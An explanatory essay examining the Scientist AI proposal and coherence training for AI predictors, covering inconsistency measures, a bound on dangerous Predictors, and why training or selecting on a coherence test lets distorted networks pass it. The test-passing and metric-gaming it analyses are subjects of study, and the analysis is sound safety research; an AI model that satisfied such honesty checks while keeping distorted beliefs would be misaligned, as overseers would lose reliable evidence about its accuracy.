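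They also claim that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must violate the consistency constraints among the probabilities of its statements, and that J penalizes it. This is true of the valve example as it stands. But if the Predictor also lowers the probability of a leak to 0.0125, the rationale supports the conclusion and the residual disappears. An objective that met the requirement above would still penalize the answer for departing from the posterior, but that penalty would have to come from the anchors.

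The penalty also depends on which statements the Explainer proposes. If it proposed "the engineer's office is on the third floor", the Predictor could answer 0.01 whether or not the statement was true, and the two routes would agree. Only statements that affect the answer can expose an error. The rule about reported claims guarantees some relevant statements, but for other questions the paper relies on the Explainer being well trained. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network may hold internal information that it never expresses as a statement, so the Explainer would not reveal it.

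The Scientist AI proposal relies on other relations besides total probability. A latent statement's paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions are also expected to fix its meaning, and the proposal suggests testing a trained Predictor on these relations. Since J is meant to penalize violations of them too, training and testing may use the same questions unless developers keep them separate.

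### Inconsistency as a single number

In the introduction on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues describe training as "aimed solely at removing indefensible epistemic inconsistencies". They cite work on probabilistic dependency graphs by Oliver Richardson, one of the paper's authors, for this idea.

*Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) introduced a kind of graph that can represent conflicting beliefs. In a dependency graph, each node is a variable, and each arrow carries a belief about one variable given another, along with a weight for how much confidence that belief deserves. Two arrows that point to the same variable can carry conflicting beliefs. A Bayesian network, an older tool, always encodes one consistent distribution, so its user has to resolve any conflict before writing the beliefs down.

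Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, measures the conflict by scoring joint distributions over the variables. A distribution's score is the weighted sum, over all arrows, of the KL divergence between the probabilities under that distribution and the probabilities on the arrow, where the weights are the arrows' confidence weights. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest score that any joint distribution can achieve.

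Take four of the incoherent network's answers in the grass example, each with a confidence weight of 1. Their inconsistency is about 0.008, and the best-fitting distribution moves every answer a little:

| Question | Network | Best-fitting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Wet, given rain | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Wet, given no rain | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Wet | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Like Andrews and Sarkar's betting score, this measure covers all the relations among the chosen beliefs at once. The confidence weights determine which beliefs change. If we hold the 0.50 with unlimited confidence, only the other beliefs can change, and the inconsistency doubles to 0.016. Richardson proves that adding a belief, or raising confidence in one, can never lower the inconsistency.

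Anchors fit into the same scheme because an observation is a belief with probability 1. If the network gives wet grass a probability of 0.50 and someone sees that the grass is wet, the inconsistency is −log 0.50 = 0.69, which is the standard loss for a probabilistic prediction. Richardson proves that when a graph contains a predictor and a whole dataset held with unlimited confidence, the graph's inconsistency equals the usual cross-entropy loss, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor. Squared error and several other common losses are also inconsistencies of suitable graphs. On this account, an anchor is a belief that training may not change. This explains how "removing inconsistencies" could lead to the posterior if the graph contains the right fixed beliefs.

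*Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that computing the inconsistency of a probabilistic dependency graph is equivalent to doing inference in it. The paper gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the graph is close enough to a tree, but the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all graphs is unlikely to exist. An exact inconsistency penalty on all of a Predictor's answers would therefore require the kind of calculation that an inference network is meant to avoid.

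### Removing inconsistency piece by piece

*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, including Richardson and Bengio, 2026) proposes working on small parts of the graph instead. In each round of the algorithm, "attention" determines which beliefs to check and how heavily to weight them, and "control" determines which beliefs may change and by how much. The algorithm then computes the inconsistency of the beliefs under attention and adjusts the beliefs under control to reduce it.

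The effect of reducing an inconsistency depends on what the algorithm controls. Suppose an image classifier's output disagrees with a photograph's label. The classifier learns only if the algorithm controls its weights, in which case reducing the inconsistency is ordinary training. If the algorithm controls the label instead, the result is a prediction. If it controls the photograph, the result is an adversarial example, an image altered so that the classifier gives the desired label.

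Checking only a few beliefs at a time takes less computation but underestimates the total inconsistency. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow check misses some conflicts, and that fixing one conflict can create others among the beliefs not being checked. In tests on random graphs of four to seven variables, checking every belief in each round removed 99% of the inconsistency on average, and checking a random half removed 72%.

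They also point out that making every belief uniform is a "simple but inadvisable and destructive way" to remove all inconsistency. To see whether something similar had happened, they measured how far the best-fitting joint distribution moved during the process. The average total variation distance was 0.39 when the algorithm checked everything and 0.26 when it checked half, which are large changes on a scale from 0 to 1. No data constrained the beliefs, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can make beliefs consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

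GFlowNet training is a special case of this algorithm. The conflicting beliefs are the forward and backward policies, with the rewards built into the backward policy. The algorithm weights each policy by how much more surprising a sampled path is under it than under the other. This choice is somewhat artificial, because one of the two weights is negative unless the policies agree. With these weights, the inconsistency equals the trajectory-balance loss, except that each path's squared log ratio is divided by the number of steps in the path. The loss is still zero for the same policies, but long paths, which have more steps over which errors can accumulate, no longer dominate training.

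Samiei and colleagues compared the losses on four grid tasks, each with 331,776 possible end states. They measured the sum of the absolute errors in the final probabilities, which runs from 0 to 2. On one of the harder tasks, dividing the loss by length, an adjustment that came from the theory, reduced the median error from 1.74 to 1.23. It also reduced the error of a related loss on that task from 1.49 to 1.24. On the other three tasks, the adjustment made little difference to the final errors. Even on the task where it helped, the networks remained far from the target, although they had found more than 99% of the high-reward states.

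Another of their results bears on the claim that a Predictor trained to remove inconsistencies has no goals. A dependency graph can represent preferences as well as beliefs, by treating undesirable outcomes as surprising. If the algorithm controls an agent's action and holds the agent's beliefs about the world fixed, minimizing inconsistency amounts to maximizing expected utility. If it controls the beliefs instead, the result is wishful thinking. For example, suppose the agent believes a leak has a probability of 0.25, a leak has a utility of −1 and no leak a utility of 0, and the belief and the preference have equal weight. The best-fitting distribution then gives a leak a probability of 0.11, and repeatedly adjusting the belief to match would push it towards zero.

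Samiei and colleagues expect wishful thinking to cause more inconsistency later, presumably when new evidence arrives. That may be true where there is such evidence, but data will never settle many questions about rare harms. Removing inconsistency therefore isn't enough to keep a Predictor disinterested. Whether it stays disinterested depends on which beliefs are in the graph and which of them training is allowed to change, so Scientist AI needs its separate ban on rewarding consequences.

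### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even with a perfect objective, training would stop before J reached zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is that an imperfect Predictor is dangerous. They fix a harmful event and count a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. The posterior serves as the judge of this risk. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same value of J. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

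probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof only adds up the shares over all the bands, so the strength of the result depends on R and C being small.

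The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical conversation turns with each user, or 10,000 in total, all in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

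The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A network uses the same weights for all 10,000 answers, so a single bias, such as a tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm, could produce all the errors. In that case the share might be closer to one in a hundred. An appendix acknowledges more generally that dangerous Predictors need not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions along which networks can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

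The argument that C is small depends on the ban on rewarding consequences. Without such rewards, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if they shared some feature that the optimizer responds to. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing Predictors within the same loss band. If gradients, residuals or other training features predicted which Predictors belonged to a stand-in for the dangerous group, C could be large.

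Coherence plays a limited part in this argument because any Predictor, dangerous or harmless, must be coherent enough to reach a low-loss band. The consistency terms in J help determine which Predictors are in the band, but they cannot separate two with the same total loss.

The theorem itself needs only the limit on C, along with the technical condition that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. The wider safety argument needs more:

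- R has to be small for the harm in question.
- The prior and the dataset must be neutral, so that nobody has chosen them to steer the posterior towards harm.
- The posterior itself must be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Approving each answer separately is not enough, because many small increases in risk can add up.

For readers who doubt the limit on C, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that does not assume it. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. The result does not show that a Predictor is safe if its training stops before that point, as all real training does.

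Nobody can directly compute C or R for a practical system. R is especially hard to estimate by sampling, because a network with random weights would almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, particularly the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but they say that a search that found none would not certify it without either a structural argument for why such Predictors are rare or a calibrated way of sampling from the bands.

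## Why does training on a test reduce what passing it shows?

A test result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. If consistency training makes honest and distorted networks almost equally likely to pass a coherence test, a pass is only weak evidence that a network is honest.

### The same result with and without training

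Suppose a developer runs a batch of coherence tests on a network and passes it if the average residual stays below a chosen limit. In this example, an honest network is one whose errors follow no systematic pattern. Nobody has measured how often honest and distorted networks pass, so every number here is an assumption. One network in ten is distorted. Without consistency training, an honest network passes with probability 0.9 and a distorted one with 0.3. With consistency training, these probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.97. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 networks.

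| | Without consistency training | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest networks that pass | 810 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Distorted networks that pass | 30 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass (honest to distorted) | 3 | 1.02 |
| Chance of distortion after a pass | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure (distorted to honest) | 7 | 3 |
| Chance of distortion after a failure | 44% | 25% |
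| Networks that fail | 160 | 12 |

By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the network is honest. A pass raises them to 27 to 1 in the first case but only to about 9.2 to 1 in the second.

After training, a failure is still evidence that a network is distorted, because a distorted network remains three times as likely to fail as an honest one. But failures are now rare, so the test exposes only 3 of the 100 distorted networks, compared with 70 before training.

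Running more tests of the same kind may not help much. A trained network would have to pass about 54 independent tests to provide as much evidence as an untrained network provides by passing one. But tests of one network are not independent, because all the answers come from the same weights. If training has removed the residuals on one set of questions, it has probably removed them on similar questions too, so passing later tests adds little evidence.

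All of this depends on the assumed 0.97. If training raised the pass rate of honest networks to 0.99 and left that of distorted networks at 0.3, the ratio would be 3.3, and a pass would be slightly stronger evidence of honesty than before. So whether training makes a pass less informative depends on whether it can remove a distorted network's residuals without removing the distortion.

### A residual can disappear while the error stays

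Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, points out an inequality that connects residuals with errors. Let a be the network's direct answer to a question, b the answer implied by its other answers, and t the correct value, which a and b should both equal. Since a − b = (a − t) − (b − t), it follows that

|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|.

The left side is the residual, and the right side is the sum of the two errors. A residual of 0.19 means that the errors add up to at least 0.19, so one of the two answers must be wrong by at least 0.095. A residual of zero doesn't show that the errors are small, because a and b can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case of a forecaster that answers 50% to every question and passes their checks on negation, paraphrase and total probability.

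A consistency loss trains the network to reduce only the left side of the inequality. We can follow the right side in the valve example, where the network gives an injury a probability of 0.01 but its answers about a leak imply 0.20. Suppose the posterior agrees with the answers about the leak. Suppose also that training only reduces the squared residual, by small gradient steps on the log-odds of each answer (log(p/(1 − p)), a common scale for network outputs). The probability of an injury without a leak stays at zero.

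| | Posterior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Leak | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Injury, given a leak | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Injury, by way of the leak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Residual, in log-odds | 0 | 3.21 | 0 |
| Sum of the two errors, in log-odds | 0 | 3.21 | 3.21 |

Training has eliminated the residual without reducing the combined error. The direct answer has moved some way towards the posterior, but the answer about the leak, which was right, is now badly wrong. In a real network the answers share weights, so the correction would divide differently between them. But training on the residual does not favour the correct answer over the false one.

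In practice, too, models can have small residuals and sizeable errors, even without training on consistency. Potash put total-probability questions with known answers to seven commercial language models. When a model's residual was at most 0.1 log-odds (about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%), its direct answer was still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, depending on the model. Some of that error comes from questions that gave evidence only in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably translate into a different number from the one Potash intended.

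### Predictors with the same loss

The objective J proposed for Scientist AI includes more than consistency terms, but any test that measures what J already measures has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues prove a safety bound that compares Predictors within one narrow band of loss. A test of overall loss alone would give nearly the same result for every Predictor in that band, so its likelihood ratio there would be close to 1.

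For example, suppose for simplicity that the posterior gives 0.20 on every query. One Predictor always answers 0.01 on safety queries, which make up 1% of training, and answers correctly on the rest. Another answers about 0.165 on every query. If the loss is the KL divergence from the posterior, both have an overall loss of about 0.0043, even though the first Predictor's errors disable its own guardrail and the second only slightly underestimates every probability.

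Testing accuracy on the safety queries alone would easily distinguish the two Predictors, whose losses there are 0.43 and 0.0043, but it would require the posterior. A coherence test on those queries does not need the posterior, but it can detect the first Predictor's false answers only if they conflict with its other answers, and the consistency terms penalize those conflicts.

Knowing which band a Predictor is in would still be useful if dangerous Predictors were rarer in the lower bands. The main theorem does not account for this, since it uses the largest dangerous share found in any band. A refined version in the appendix treats each band separately, but Bengio and colleagues do not show that the dangerous share falls as the loss falls.

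Their argument also conflicts mildly with using trained residuals as evidence. It concludes that training does not favour dangerous Predictors, which depends on residuals and other training features being poor predictors of danger within a band, but a coherence test is informative there only if residuals predict danger well. The appendix quantifies this trade-off by bounding the growth of the dangerous share during training by the largest factor by which any visible feature raises the probability of danger. If failing a test on trained questions raised that probability from 10% to 25%, the bound would be at least 2.5.

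A factor of 2.5 would do little harm if dangerous Predictors were as rare as Bengio and colleagues expect, and they don't claim that the features carry no information. But a developer can't argue both that trained residuals are a powerful detector of danger and that they provide training with almost no information about which Predictors are dangerous. The developer could avoid this conflict by using residuals on questions that were never used in training.

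### Confidence from the training instead of the test

The likelihood ratio is only half of the calculation. Training also affects the share of networks that are distorted in the first place, and a large enough improvement there can outweigh the damage to the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument about any measurable stand-in for alignment. In the terms used here, the equation is

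odds of honesty after a pass = odds of honesty before the test × (chance that an honest network passes / chance that a distorted one passes),

and every quantity on the right side depends on how the developer trains.

Suppose consistency training reduces the share of distorted networks from 10% to 2%. A trained network that passes the test then has about a 2% chance of being distorted, compared with 3.6% for an untrained network that passes, even though the trained network's pass provides almost no evidence. With these pass rates, training is the better choice if it brings the share of distorted networks below about 3.6%. The post rejects both the rule that one should always train on such a measure and the rule that one never should.

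This is a good reply, because the likelihood ratios could be misread to mean that a less informative test implies a worse network. A consistency loss could well make most predictors more honest, and a developer who left it out just to keep a test informative might end up with a more dangerous system. But the reply depends on the claim that the share of distorted networks fell, and the test used in training can hardly check that claim. With the pass rates above, 1,000 trained networks would produce 12 failures if 10% were distorted and about 10 if 2% were. Without the training, the same change would reduce the failures from 160 to 112.

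So the developer needs some other reason to think that consistency training repairs distortions instead of spreading them. The post suggests looking at the rest of the loss. Adding one unit of incentive to pass a test will change little if the existing loss is already ten units lower for one kind of distorted network than for another. In the valve example, inspection records might fix the probability of a leak at 0.25, and accident reports might fix the probability of an injury given a leak at 0.80. If the data terms are strong enough to hold those two answers there, only the direct answer can move, and the same consistency loss raises it from 0.01 to 0.20. The training argument works very well when good data fix the answers to the linked questions, but it is much weaker for rare harms, which have few records.

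The timing of the training may also matter. The post argues that some measures are harder to fake early on, when a network is weak, so training on them at that stage could steer it towards honesty before other tendencies become fixed. This is plausible, but the post offers an analogy with raising children and no experiments.

Bengio and colleagues require that J be zero only at the posterior. This is meant to give a stronger training argument, because a Predictor that reached zero would be honest regardless of its test results. But training stops at some positive loss, and having a unique zero does not by itself determine how close to the posterior a Predictor with that loss must be. Under the requirement, each answer must converge to the posterior as J goes to zero, but at no specified rate, so some answers may converge much later than others.

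We can see how much a low loss could guarantee by again assuming that the loss on each query is the KL divergence from the posterior. Suppose J is 0.0001 and safety queries make up 1% of training. The average loss on the safety queries is then at most 0.01, since otherwise they alone would push J above 0.0001. Two limits follow:

- The root-mean-square error on safety queries is at most 0.07, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.
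- At most 2.3% of safety queries can have an error as bad as answering 0.01 where the posterior gives 0.20, because each such error has a loss of 0.43.

These guarantees are much stronger than anything a small coherence residual provides, but they apply to averages. For a million equally weighted safety queries, 2.3% is about 23,000, more than the 10,000 coordinated errors in the mental-health chatbot example. For a group of queries that makes up only a millionth of training, the same calculation allows an average loss of 100, which is too high to rule anything out.

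Bengio and colleagues accept a limit of this kind in their own accuracy argument. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident when the posterior is not. At one setting of their definition, an answer below 0.05 counts as a failure if the posterior is above 0.10, so answering 0.01 when the posterior is 0.20 would be a failure. They prove that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on deployment queries, the share of such failures among those queries shrinks to zero with enough training. They add that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

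Unlike the loss in this calculation, a usable J cannot contain the posterior, so someone would have to prove that a low J implies a small average distance from the posterior. With such a proof, the argument would have an advantage over a behavioural test, because people could check the proof and audit the training code without querying the Predictor, and no change in its answers could affect the outcome. For now, this is a reason to work on the objective, but it gives little reason to be confident in any particular network.

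### Choosing a network by its score

A developer can also use a coherence test without putting it in the loss, by training several networks and keeping one that passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the 2025 post that the previous one replies to, argues that this reduces what passing shows far less than training on the test does. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer discards every model that fails and tries another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains on the test instead, and every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour that passes, the chance is probably still about 10%. The first figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the post acknowledges that the second is a guess about how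 gradient descent would behave.

Discarding a network that fails and trying another doesn't change the pass rates, because each attempt is a fresh draw that the test filters exactly as it did the first. Gradient descent instead changes a particular network until it passes. The post compares this to trying to give money to a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers to translate a phrase, and pays the first who can, will probably find a French speaker. But someone who first puts up a poster announcing the phrase will probably pay a person who looked it up.

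The advantage depends on the attempts being fresh draws, and in practice many are not. Developers often choose among checkpoints, which are versions of one network saved at different points in a training run. If the run has produced a distortion, most of its later checkpoints probably share it, so testing another one gives the network another chance to pass but is unlikely to turn up an honest version. The table again uses the first set of assumed numbers, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3 and one run in ten distorted. It assumes that the checkpoints in a run are either all honest or all distorted, but that their test results are independent.

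| How the developer obtained a network that passes | Chance of distortion |
|---|---|
| Tested one finished network | 3.6% |
| Trained new networks, each a fresh draw, until one passed | 3.6% |
| Kept one that passed out of 3 checkpoints | 6.8% |
| Kept one that passed out of 10 checkpoints | 9.7% |

With ten checkpoints, a distorted run has a 97% chance of producing at least one pass, so selection weakens the evidence from a pass as much as training on the test did in the first example. This is close to the worst case. If the checkpoints' residuals rise and fall together, a distorted run that fails once will usually fail every time, and the chance of distortion stays near 3.6%. Still, a report that a network passed means little unless it also gives the number of versions the developer tried.

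New training runs can be correlated as well. Commenters on both posts object that a laboratory's methods come from the same people and ideas, so they may all work or all fail. Suppose the 10% is the chance that a method always produces distorted networks, and that otherwise it never does. If the first network fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is distorted is 21%, because the first failure is still evidence against the method. A developer who ignores the first failure would put it at 3.6%. The reply recommends using good tests on disposable runs, so that the failures help show which methods to abandon.

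Selection is also expensive. Under these assumptions the developer would discard about one run in six, and in the reply's example each run costs $10 billion. The developer would therefore be tempted to adjust a failed network a little and test it again, which is a slow form of training on the test.

The rules for Scientist AI do not prevent this. Besides banning rewards for consequences, Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of checkpoint should depend only on measures derived from the fixed dataset. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest residuals on questions drawn from that dataset would seem to follow this rule. It would give the developer no way to reward a Predictor for steering the world, but the residuals would no longer be independent evidence about the chosen checkpoint.

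### The same penalty as a metric and a training term

Using one measure for both training and evaluation is very tempting because coherence penalties are easy to compute and need no correct answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a family of these penalties based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. For probabilities, the paper uses de Finetti's theorem and the betting score described earlier. Similar penalties apply to purchases under a budget and to investments under uncertainty. In each case, the developer generates artificial problems, collects the model's responses and computes a penalty that is zero when the responses are coherent. The developer can then report the penalty as an evaluation or add it to the training loss.

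Andrews proposes both uses but does not discuss how one affects the other. Andrews also suggests that a second model could search for new problems on which the penalty is high. Training would then cover more problems, but if the same model also supplied the evaluation problems, the developer would again be reporting the training loss.

Andrews points out that, because the condition is "if and only if", a model that passes cannot fail any further test of rationality on the same responses. The check already covers everything the axioms imply for those responses, which makes it a clearly better evaluation than a handful of separate laws. But once training has driven the penalty to zero on a set of answers, those answers will pass every coherence test, whether the distribution behind them is the posterior or a distorted one. Andrews is explicit that a coherent model's beliefs "could be arbitrary",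 and recommends the penalties only alongside other signals. Any further evidence about a network trained this way has to come from facts about the world or from answers to questions that training did not use.

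## Does coherence track accuracy, and does the link survive optimization?

Among language models not trained for coherence, more coherent models tend to be more accurate, and within a single model, answers that break a law of probability tend to be further from the truth. Optimizing coherence directly makes this link much less dependable. When researchers adjusted one forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, the violations they targeted shrank by half or more, but its forecasts became slightly better or slightly worse depending on which law they enforced.

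### Large residuals mark poor answers

Potash tested the law of total probability on questions with exact known answers. In one of them, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model has to infer from each source's track record which kind it is. Potash asked five questions in separate calls (correct answers in parentheses): how probable it is that the plant will close (0.307), that one source, a local gazette, is careful (0.258), that the gazette is careless (0.742), that the plant will close given that the gazette is careful (0.114), and that it will close given that the gazette is careless (0.374). The correct answers obey the law, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The residual is the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer about the closure and the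 answer that its other four imply.

Seven models each took 130 such tests. The errors in the table are those of the direct answer, also in log-odds.

| Model | Average residual | Rank correlation of residual and error | Average error when the residual is at most 0.1 | Average error when it is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2 tests) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4 tests) |
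| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16 tests) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20 tests) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25 tests) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26 tests) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32 tests) |

If the correct answer is 0.50, an error of 0.41 means answering about 0.60 (or 0.40), and an error of 1.68 means answering about 0.84 (or 0.16). So for Gemini, a large residual is a useful warning that the answer may be inaccurate.

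Part of the correlation follows from the inequality between residuals and errors, as Potash points out, but the inequality doesn't explain why errors were usually smaller when residuals were small. The difficulty of the questions probably explains some of that. Nearly all the residuals and errors were close to zero when the records stated every probability and the question was a plain calculation, and both grew when the records used words such as "usually". Any test set that mixes easy and hard questions will show some correlation between residuals and errors.

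A residual also does not show which answer is wrong. The direct answer was wrong more often for Gemini, and the implied answer more often for Haiku and DeepSeek. Across all the tests, the implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Scientist AI's slower route through the Explainer computes this kind of implied answer. In these seven models, that route would have made some answers more accurate and others less accurate.

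Occasionally the residual reveals the specific mistake. Potash asked DeepSeek for the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, although its other answers implied the correct value, 0.605. Its answer exactly matches the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, so the model had answered a question about correlation instead of causation.

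Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgments. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's tended to stay away from zero, typically by 0.28 log-odds, compared with 0.11 for GLM. For most models these lasting inconsistencies varied from question to question, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them either. Simple tests would have missed nearly all of this, because the probabilities each model gave the possible states of the unknown fact typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

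### More coherent models forecast better

A correlation within one model helps a user decide which answers to distrust. It doesn't show whether more coherent models are also more accurate, which is closer to what a developer comparing predictors wants to know. On Potash's figures, the rank correlation between a model's average residual and its average error is about 0.85, but with only seven models.

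Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in fifteen models. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, each model gave probabilities for 14 linked events about the next day's return. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

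Coherence varied far more than accuracy. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Knowledge could help little on this task. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the stock's history and took all 14 probabilities from that curve would be perfectly coherent and would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the range. A model could therefore score badly mainly by giving probabilities that didn't fit one sensible distribution, which would also make it incoherent. The correlation between coherence and accuracy might well be lower on questions where knowledge matters more.

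The wording of the query also changed coherence a lot. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. When they asked the questions separately and added a note that the requester had drunk coffee that morning, its incoherence rose. Neither change added information about the stock. Coherence can evidently change a lot without any change in the information available to a model, which is a reason to be careful about using it as a training target.

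The earlier study by Paleka and colleagues used questions about real events that had resolved by August 2024, some from forecasting websites and some generated from news articles. They tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 against ten laws. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between violation size, measured by a bettor's guaranteed profit, and Brier score.

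| Law tested | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten laws combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues tested ten laws on two sets of questions with two measures of violation, and 0.92 is the highest of the resulting 40 correlations. With so few forecasters, the highest of 40 will look stronger than it is. Still, the product rule did well on both sets and both measures. It also predicted forecasting accuracy better than a standard test of academic knowledge did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38), so general ability is probably not the whole explanation. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability is part of the explanation, because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting.

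The result for the law of total probability is less encouraging for Scientist AI, which relies on that law more than on any other. The correlation was close to zero on the news questions by both measures, and it was 0.20 by one measure and 0.77 by the other on the website questions. This doesn't contradict Potash, who compared answers within a model and used questions where the linked fact was clearly relevant. Paleka and colleagues paired real-world questions that another model had rated as related, many of which may have been only weakly linked. If the answer to one question barely depends on the other, a forecaster can pass the test without knowing much about either.

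### Making a forecaster's answers fit together

If coherent forecasters are more accurate, it is natural to try to improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster for this purpose. It changes no weights. It wraps an existing forecaster and answers each question in four steps:

1. Generate one or more linked questions, such as the negation of the original.
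2. Ask the existing forecaster all of them separately.
3. Find the coherent set of answers that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit when trading against the original answers.
4. Return the new answer to the original question and discard the rest.

For a claim and its negation, the third step amounts to averaging, in log-odds, the direct estimate for the claim and the estimate implied by its negation. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. The negation implies 0.5 for the claim, and averaging this with 0.7 in log-odds adjusts the claim to about 0.604 and its negation to about 0.396.

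One round of this doesn't make the wrapped forecaster coherent, because it adjusts each answer against different neighbours. Suppose three successive paraphrases of a question receive forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The system averages the first with the second, and the second with the third, which gives about 0.55 and 0.65 for two questions that mean the same thing. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four levels deep. Enforcing all ten laws would take 49 calls per question at one level and cost about $2,500 per question at four levels, even with a cheap model. They tested only three laws, with GPT-4o mini as the base forecaster.

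The next table shows how the most heavily adjusted version in each case did on the news questions. Violations are measured as guaranteed profits, and the Brier score before any adjustment was 0.185.

| Law enforced | Average violation before | Average violation after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 and 0.013 | 0.003 and 0.001 | 0.202 |
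| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation removed about 90% of negation violations but made the forecasts worse. Enforcing paraphrase or total probability made them slightly better. Paleka and colleagues had expected total probability to improve accuracy because it makes the forecaster take related considerations into account, but they did not consider the results clear evidence that it does. Overall, they report no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with laws the system had not enforced. They conclude that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting better.

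These preliminary runs used one small model that is now old. They show that coherence can rise while accuracy falls, but not how often that happens.

### A theorem that promises improvement

The negation result seems surprising given a theorem that, like the betting argument, goes back to de Finetti. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, replacing it with the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true. If the answers are 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

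| Answers | Total squared error if the claim is true | Total squared error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

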